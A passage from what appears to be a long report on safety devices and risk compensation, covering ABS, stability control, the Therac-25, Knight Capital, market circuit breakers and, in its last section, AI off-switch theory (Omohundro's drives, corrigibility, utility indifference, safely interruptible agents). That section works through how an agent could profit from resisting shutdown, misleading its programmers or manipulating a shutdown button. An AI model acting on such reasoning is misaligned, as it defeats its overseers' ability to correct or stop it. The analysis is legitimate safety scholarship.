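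A British study by the research laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with ABS, even when they knew about the system, so ignorance was not the whole problem.

The 2009 figures fit Wilde's theory for deaths, which barely changed, but not for crashes in general, which fell by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans and stayed down for years. Peltzman's version predicts more harm to people outside the car. Less serious collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals did rise, but fatal ones fell by 13%. The run-off-road effect shrank from 28% to 9%, as one would expect if drivers were learning. Nobody has explained the remaining 9%, which could come from panicky steering, compensation on wet roads or both.

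The evidence on ABS supports only the conclusion of a 2006 literature review by the Flemish road safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, that behaviour "sometimes" offsets the benefits of safety measures. SMU's *Anti-Lock Braking Systems*, a set of physics lecture slides, gives a stronger version, in which drivers felt safer and took more risks, so accident rates didn't fall.

### Stability control and motorcycles

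Electronic stability control (ESC) uses the same wheel sensors and valves as ABS, plus sensors for the steering angle and the car's rotation. When the car starts to turn more or less than the driver is steering, ESC brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to bring it back on course. Unlike ABS, which works only when the driver brakes, ESC can act without any driver input.

Crash data showed a large benefit from ESC almost immediately. In 2007, NHTSA estimated that adding ESC to vehicles with ABS reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks and vans. For cars, the combined effect of the two systems is 1.09 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.70, or 30% fewer such crashes than with neither. A 2011 update estimated that ESC reduced fatal crashes of all kinds by roughly a fifth in both vehicle types. The United States has required ESC in new passenger vehicles since September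 2011, so in practice they all have ABS too.

ESC may have avoided the troubles of ABS because it has no pedal technique for drivers to learn or get wrong. It also rarely activates in ordinary driving, so many people hardly know they have it, and drivers can't compensate for something they haven't noticed.

ABS itself has done better on motorcycles than in cars. A locked front wheel can quickly throw the rider to the ground, and riders who know this tend to brake too gently in an emergency. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared motorcycles fitted with optional ABS to the same models without it. Its first studies found fatal crash rates more than 30% lower with ABS, and a later update with more data found them about 22% lower. Riders who pay extra for ABS may be more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the comparison with cars suggests that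 the same device can save far more lives where the failure it prevents is itself likely to kill.

### "Brakes are what let cars go fast"

Lieu, who wants the United States to lead in AI, ends his case for a kill switch by writing, "Brakes are what let cars go fast." The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike makes a similar case for its AI Kill Switch, a product that stops a company's misbehaving AI agents and cuts off their network access. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called security "the accelerant and the safety net" for new technology and compared the product to airbags, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*.

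Brakes do let people travel faster. Nobody would drive at 100 km/h without them, and railways ran longer and faster trains once they had reliable air brakes. But the argument that brakes allow speed describes risk compensation and counts it as a benefit. That can be reasonable, because speed is valuable and a car with good brakes may be both faster and safer than one without. Whether it is reasonable depends on how much faster people go and on who gets hurt. Drivers are usually in the car when it crashes, while an AI company may bear only a small part of the harm that its model does to others.

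Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another cybersecurity company, told Cybernews that Kurtz was right about brakes but that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". Somebody first has to notice that an agent is doing harm and work out which agent it is. ABS has the same limit, because it only helps a driver who has seen the danger. Drivers also brake often enough to learn how long their cars take to stop, whereas a company that never uses its kill switch could easily overestimate how well it works.

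If a safeguard halves the risk of each task, total risk still rises when the number of tasks more than doubles. Suppose companies give AI agents a risky kind of task 100 times a year, and each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year. A new safeguard then halves the risk per task to 1 in 2,000, and companies feel confident enough to run 250 such tasks a year. The expected number of accidents rises by a quarter, to 250 × 0.0005 = 0.125. Society might still accept this if the extra tasks were useful enough. If the accident were a catastrophe, the total risk would matter far more than the risk per task.

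### Models of safety in a race

The calculation takes the growth in use as given. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on international competition, tries to explain that growth. In its model, two states race to deploy a powerful technology such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and may gain a level at the end of every period. A state can wait, use the most capable version it can build, or use a less capable version that it understands better. The most capable version gives the best chance of winning but the highest risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. States have a reason to wait because the technology is completely safe at level 3.

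A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −e. Here e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much each side dreads the other's victory.

Suppose two states are tied at level 2, with the numbers from the paper's low-enmity example. Enmity is 0.3, the less capable version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt, and a state has a 25% chance of gaining a level in each period. An attempt fails harmlessly 50% of the time with the less capable version and 5% of the time with the most capable one. If the most capable version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, then in the model neither state gains by switching to it while the other uses the less capable version. They can therefore both settle on the less capable version, and the race then has about a 9% chance of ending in disaster.

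Suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 18%. Each state would now rather use it than hold back and risk losing, so both use it, and the probability of a disaster rises to about 19%. The researchers would have to cut the risk of the most capable version to about 8% to make the race safer than it was at the start.

This calculation assumes, as Stafford and colleagues do, that the rivals settle on the safest course of action that neither wants to abandon. If they were already using the most capable version, making it safer would reduce the risk. They are more likely to be using it already when enmity is higher so, oddly, safety research helps most reliably when the rivals are reckless.

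Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it has, it will cut corners, whereas a laggard with little chance may give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found some support for this in a simplified race between people, where those who were behind chose "Unsafe" more often. Players also responded to their opponents' last moves. But people playing a game have far less at stake than a government or an AI company, so this shows only that the motive to cut corners is natural.

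A related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe deals with AI companies that can trade safety against performance in small steps. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model, explains how a safety breakthrough can fail to make AI safer. The breakthrough reduces the risk at any given level of performance, but companies can use it to build more powerful systems, and competition pushes them to do so until they may be taking as much risk as before. The exception is a company that already gets all the performance it practically can. It can't trade the extra safety for more performance, so its systems become safer.

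The two models differ on how likely a safety improvement is to raise total risk, rather than just reduce it less than expected. Modeling Cooperation calls this an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires a particular rule for who wins the race and an improvement that works at every level of performance. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it happens over a wide range of settings, probably partly because the states choose among a few separate versions, so a small change in safety can lead both to make a much riskier choice. Real AI companies can adjust performance gradually, but they also face some all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release a model. Neither model has been fitted to data, so they are more useful for identifying when a safety improvement could raise total risk than for estimating the size of the increase.

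Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less dangerous version safe enough to be an attractive substitute. They don't conclude that safety research is harmful.

Regulation can have a similar problem. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it. It finds that weak rules for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable rules for both can improve safety and performance together.

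### Do safeguards make people rely more on AI?

Some researchers already apply risk compensation to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, warns that seat belts and similar features can lead people to take more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies Wilde's theory to groups of language-model agents, so it provides little evidence about human users. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether people rely more on AI because it has safeguards.

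The nearest evidence comes from *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a tool that warns people about risks, such as overconfident or flattering answers, while they use a chatbot. Of 45 participants, 38 said they had become more cautious while still finding AI useful, and their overall trust did not measurably change. These results are self-reported and cover a short period of use. Warnings also draw attention to danger, while kill switches and filters mostly work out of sight and may reassure people, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to them.

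The Munich experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with AI agents. A company could give half its staff, chosen at random, an agent with a prominent stop control and the other half the same agent without one. It could then record which files and accounts each group let the agent use, how often each group checked the agent's work, and how many accidents each group had.

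## Guards in software and trading halts, 1985 to 2020

If the controller of an anti-lock braking system fails, the car still has ordinary brakes. The Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, had much less to fall back on, because its designers relied mostly on the program that ran the machine to keep patients safe too. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

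### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the machine, which accelerated electrons into a beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the skin. For deeper ones, the beam struck a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position, the patient got far too much radiation.

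The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

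On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She was a fast typist and corrected the mistake within seconds, which exposed a timing fault:

1. The program read "x" and began setting the beam's magnets for X-rays, which took about 8 seconds.
2. The operator moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the 8 seconds had passed.
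3. The program looked for corrections only during the first of several short delays that made up the 8 seconds. It missed hers and kept the X-ray settings for the beam.
4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did pick up the correction and put the turntable in the electron position.

The program apparently didn't check that the two settings agreed. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" for "proceed", as she usually did after a pause. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

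His doctor had prescribed 180 rads (the rad was then the unit of radiation dose). Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month. The operator and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which AECL's engineers had failed to do because they typed too slowly.

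### Why operators pressed "P"

The Therac-25 displayed some errors only as the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a serious error the operator had to reset the machine, but after a "pause" she could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator resumed treatment four times because the screen showed "no dose" after each attempt. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

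This was reasonable, given what the operators knew. Nearly every pause they had seen was harmless, and the screen indicated too little radiation. The beam was too strong for the dose sensors to measure, so an enormous overdose produced a low reading. The Tyler operator testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of the two Tyler deaths, criticises the machine for not shutting down permanently once it had detected that something was very wrong.

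Canadian regulators had asked for roughly that in November 1985. They wanted every dose-rate malfunction to end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of restarts from five to three. It had also redesigned a switch that it suspected of causing the Hamilton accident, and told hospitals this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns a few months later, hospital staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim.

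The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At a training centre in Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students were learning to use it. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries. Because the protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, nobody was hurt and the error looked like a nuisance. It stayed in the software that AECL reused.

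In January 1987 a different error caused another overdose in Yakima. The program kept a number that was supposed to be zero only when the turntable was in position, and added one to it each time it ran the check. Because the number was stored in a single byte, it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator gave the command to proceed at that moment, the check let the beam through. A patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April of complications related to the overdose, though he also had terminal cancer.

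The FDA then told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL's eventual repairs included a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software is doing. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that fixing individual programming errors does not make a machine safe. In a 2017 follow-up article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson reported that software still often replaced such interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Hardware was a good remedy for the Therac-25 because a circuit can measure the strength of a beam without relying on the program. Such a circuit would be harder to build for a danger that has no simple physical measure.

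### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a stockbroker in New Jersey, had nothing like AECL's new circuit between its software and the market, even though money is easy to measure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

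Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done some of this work. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and did not test Power Peg afterwards.

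In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that used to switch on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second person to check. On the eighth server the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it.

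From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

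Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened. But their monitoring tool could not block orders, raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account in which many of the trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for some strategies when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

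The engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which let the flag start Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the commission adopted in November 2010, already required the missing controls. Brokers with direct access to the exchanges must have controls that block erroneous orders, such as duplicates, and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but by mistake it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that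 they worked. It had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's loss from the accident was almost 40 times as large, so the firm had a financial reason to prevent it, but nobody had looked for this particular danger.

### Stopping a whole market

A capital limit stops one firm, whereas a trading halt, also called a market circuit breaker, automatically pauses a whole market after a large price move. A halt wouldn't have stopped Knight, because the firm was buying some shares while selling others and so had little effect on the market average.

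American exchanges adopted trading halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported on the crash in January 1988, and Bloomberg's *Do 'Circuit Breakers' Calm Markets or Panic Them?* (2020) credits that report as the first to recommend circuit breakers. Some large investors had been using a strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling more as prices fell. The task force argued that a pause would give buyers time to come forward and let firms check who could still pay.

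The first trading-halt rules set their limits in points instead of percentages, so the percentage fall needed to stop trading shrank as the Dow rose. When the Dow first hit a limit, on 27 October 1997, the required 350-point fall was only about 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after it resumed, the Dow reached the second limit, 550 points, and the market closed early.

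The current rules use the S&P 500, a broader index. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes three thresholds, each measured from the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days:

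| Date | Time of halt | Change by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had begun trading on their main exchange.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so they were assessing their own rules. The index never reached the 13% threshold, but it closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, and nobody knows what it would have done without the halts.

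### The magnet effect

Investors know where the threshold is. If they expect a halt, they may sell sooner to avoid being stuck with their shares, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose the index is down 6% and a pension fund has to sell some shares by the end of the day. Selling them all at once would depress the price and cost the fund 0.5% of their value, so it would rather sell gradually. But if a halt interrupts the gradual sale, the fund expects to lose 2%. It should sell at once if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%. Its sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which may lead other funds to sell at once as well, even if none of them panics.

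In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam theorized that traders bring their trades forward when the price nears the level that triggers a halt, which makes large price moves more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar result through a different mechanism in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors constantly adjust how much risk they hold. A halt prevents this, so shares become less attractive to own as a halt approaches, and the price has to fall further before anyone will buy them. Price swings grow as the price nears the threshold, and the chance of reaching it rises faster and faster.

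In January 2016, after a crash the previous year, China's exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing for the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, a 5% fall triggered the halt, and the loss reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt.

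Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the two days of halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading adjusts prices to new information. Investors also had ordinary reasons to sell that week, including weak manufacturing figures and a falling currency, so the rule probably did not cause the whole decline. But the speed of the fall from 5% to 7% is hard to explain without the rule. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that a market as volatile as China's needs a wider limit than the American one.

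Evidence from the United States is mixed. Chen and colleagues studied trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market approached the threshold, price swings and trading volume increased and further falls became more likely, as the model predicts. This method has the advantage of using data from days without a halt. However, falling markets tend to become more volatile even without a halt rule, so the rule probably doesn't account for some of this pattern.

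The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as losses approached 7%. But research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation's members have an interest in defending the rule, but its finding is direct evidence against a rush to sell. Both results are weak evidence because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, on days when bad news had already driven futures down to their overnight limit. That left little time for a magnet effect to develop.

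### The case for halts

Theory also supports critics of the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that halts do better in models where some traders know more than others, such as Greenwald and Stein's 1991 model. In a fast-moving crash, buyers may stay away because they can't tell what price their orders will get. A pause lets them see how many shares are on offer and name a price.

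Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare some crashes to bank runs, in which people withdraw their money mainly because they expect others to do so. A halt can interrupt such a run, but they also identify conditions in which it does more harm than good. On this view, expecting a halt could calm investors who are afraid of selling last, since it would stop everyone else too, but it gives those who need cash by the evening more reason to hurry. The effect of a halt therefore depends partly on which kind of investor is more common that day, which the threshold does not measure.

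### When the guarded system anticipates the limit

Excess current in a wire is dangerous in itself, but a fall in share prices may be the correct response to bad news, as much of the fall in March 2020 probably was. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market before that month's trading halts, and that the market would probably have been fine without them. He thinks regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

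Even with better measurements, a trading halt with too tight a threshold may help cause the price falls that trigger it. A fuse with too low a rating causes more nuisance trips, but it doesn't make the current rise. Regulators therefore can't choose a threshold just by counting how often prices fell that far in the past, because investors were then trading under different rules.

Testing is harder for the same reason. The MWCB Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in a yearly test to confirm that their systems can receive the halt message and send orders afterwards. Such a test would reveal a broken connection, but not how investors would behave with the index down 6% and their own money at stake. Similarly, a shutdown drill might reveal little about an AI agent that could tell it was a drill.

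## The off switch in AI theory, 1951 to today

Traders sell differently when they expect a trading halt, and an AI agent that understood its own shutdown procedure might also behave differently. In AI theory, the off switch is a human's ability to turn off an agent that may have reasons to prevent it. Most of the theory concerns idealised agents, and much of it was written before any AI system could have interfered with its own shutdown.

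Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned switching machines off in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951. He thought computers would one day imitate a brain, and asked where people would be if machines thought more intelligently than they did. People might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought they would still feel greatly humbled. He didn't discuss whether a machine might stop people from turning it off.

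Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that when a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Likewise, an operator can have a working switch but lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Knight Capital's staff had a similar problem in 2012, when they watched the firm's losses grow without understanding the cause.

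Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both intelligent enough to help people and obedient to them. He compared it to a slave, whose owner wants the same combination, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Draughts programs of the time could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

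### Why a chess robot might resist

Neither Turing nor Wiener explained why a machine would dislike being off. The American AI researcher Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine need not dislike being off to resist being turned off. He wrote that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist, because it can't win games while it is off.

Suppose such a robot expects to win 1,000 games over the next year if it stays plugged in, but there is a 5% chance that its owner will unplug it before it starts. Its expected total is then 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 wins. If it first spent the time it needs for 10 wins putting the plug out of reach, it would expect 990. A robot that maximizes wins would therefore move the plug, even without fear or any wish to survive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later summed up the argument using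 a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The argument applies to almost any goal, which is why Omohundro called self-protection a "drive". The general version uses a utility function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. For most utility functions, that average is higher if the agent keeps running and can work towards high-scoring outcomes.

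Many people have found this argument unconvincing. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls audience members at his lectures standing up, red in the face, to object. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that the fear treats AI too much like a living thing. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but people set the goals of a properly designed AI system and can make them conditional, so it need not develop ambitions of its own. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, so highly capable ones are less of a threat than Omohundro claimed.

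The point about evolution doesn't answer Omohundro, because the chess robot protects itself without any evolved instinct. The point about proper design is stronger, but he had already allowed for it. He claimed that the robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully, and in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) he described drives as tendencies that operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them". The disagreement is therefore over how hard it is to design a machine in which these drives are counteracted.

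The argument also has limits that don't depend on design. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so hiding the plug isn't among its options. Even an agent with that option will leave the plug alone if hiding it would lose more than it saves. In the example, the risk of being unplugged lowers the robot's expected total by only 50 wins, so the robot wouldn't give up 60 to remove it. An agent with a short task and little to lose has little reason to resist.

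### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, tried to design an agent without this incentive. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It should tolerate or help their attempts to change it or turn it off, and not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report the fault. Any new agents it creates should be corrigible too.

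To make the problem manageable, they studied an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. They wanted a utility function with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
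5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed reward, c, for shutting down when the button is pressed, but the size of c is difficult to choose. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 points to the agent and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by misleading them, but it loses 1 point on its normal goal by doing so.

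- If the agent behaves normally, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c.
- If it misleads them, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c.

The agent does better by misleading them whenever c is below 7.75. But if it can instead give up 1 to raise the chance of a press to 90%, such as by behaving alarmingly, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c. This beats normal behaviour whenever c is above 10.25. Only rewards between 7.75 and 10.25 are safe, and this range shrinks towards 10 as the agent has to give up less to manipulate people. Soares and colleagues point out that too high a reward could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

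Adding penalties for deception doesn't solve this either, in their view, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways to influence the programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for such loopholes, even if it finds none.

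### Utility indifference

Since the right reward depends on what the agent would otherwise achieve, Armstrong proposed adjusting it automatically. This is utility indifference. Let N be the agent's normal utility and S a utility that rewards shutting down safely. The agent gets N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where

f = E[N if nobody presses] − E[S if somebody presses]

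and E means the expected value, given the agent's first action. The adjustment f takes away what the agent expects to get from shutting down and replaces it with what it expects from carrying on. Both cases are then worth the same to it, so it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to change the chance of a press. If someone does press the button, the agent still shuts down, because f is already fixed and only S depends on what it does next.

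This meets the first requirement, but it fails in two ways. The more serious failure concerns other machines. For example, the agent might be writing software to control heavy building machinery. Including code to stop the machinery safely would reduce N from 100 to 99, while leaving it out would reduce S from 0 to −1,000, because the machines would keep running after a shutdown.

| | N | S | f | Value if someone presses |
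|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop code | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without stop code | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The adjustment compensates the agent for the whole loss of 1,000, so the agent leaves the code out to gain a single unit. It would make the same choice however small the gain or large the loss. When told to stop, the agent stops but its machines keep running.

In the other failure, the agent plans as if the button will never be pressed, so it can benefit from arranging a press whenever things go badly. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10. It will therefore build the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The same reasoning could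 lead a more capable agent to take wild gambles, or to threaten destruction so that people press the button after bad luck.

They thought a different way of reasoning about the button might fix the second problem, but saw no easy fix for the first, because utility indifference works through the compensation. They also noted that S is hard to write down. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machines at once, but if it first took down what it had built, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days. Reactor designers face the same difficulty with decay heat, except that nobody can list in advance what the agent will be doing when the button is pressed.

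### Learning to ignore interruptions

Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that plans with a known utility function. Many AI systems instead learn by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually favouring those that lead to more numerical reward. Such a system could learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that don't teach the agent to avoid interruption. The paper assumes a button exists and studies how the agent responds to it, though newspapers called the work Google's "big red button" because Orseau worked at Google DeepMind.

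Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot and carry it in. The designers want the robot to prefer fetching boxes. But if the interruptions count as part of the task, the average reward for fetching is only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

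Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to make the interruption a temporary override of the robot's own actions. To the learning program, it then looks as if the robot decided to stop. Whether the interruptions still distort what it learns depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

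- Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)
- Sarsa: target = r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In this example, γ = 0.9 and each box is a separate task. Going outside earns nothing by itself, but it lets the robot carry a box for a reward of 1. Under Q-learning, the value of going outside approaches 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even if a person stops the robot on half its trips, because Q-learning uses the value of the best next action even when the robot is forced to take another. Under Sarsa, the forced stop counts as the next action and is worth 0, so the value approaches 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out in the rain and the Sarsa robot stays in.

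Sarsa's rule estimates how well the robot will do with interruptions included, which is often what a designer wants. Orseau and Armstrong's simple fix, Safe-Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the target with one the robot would have chosen itself.

Q-learning also needs enough uninterrupted experience. If someone stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never learn the value of carrying a box. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail at random, but their success rate can approach 100% over time. An emergency stop that deliberately fails would be unacceptable on a lathe, so this proof fits training in a simulator better than a robot working among people.

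Orseau and Armstrong also prove a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They present it as a counterexample to Omohundro, since even this agent won't try to prevent interruptions. The result does show that great ability doesn't by itself lead to resistance. But the agent's learning rule leaves interruptions out of its plans, which is why it doesn't resist them. For the same reason, if the operators switch it off every night at two, it won't put down what it is carrying beforehand. The proofs also assume that the designers chose the right reward. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether the property extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers now commonly train language models with methods of that kind.

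### The off-switch game

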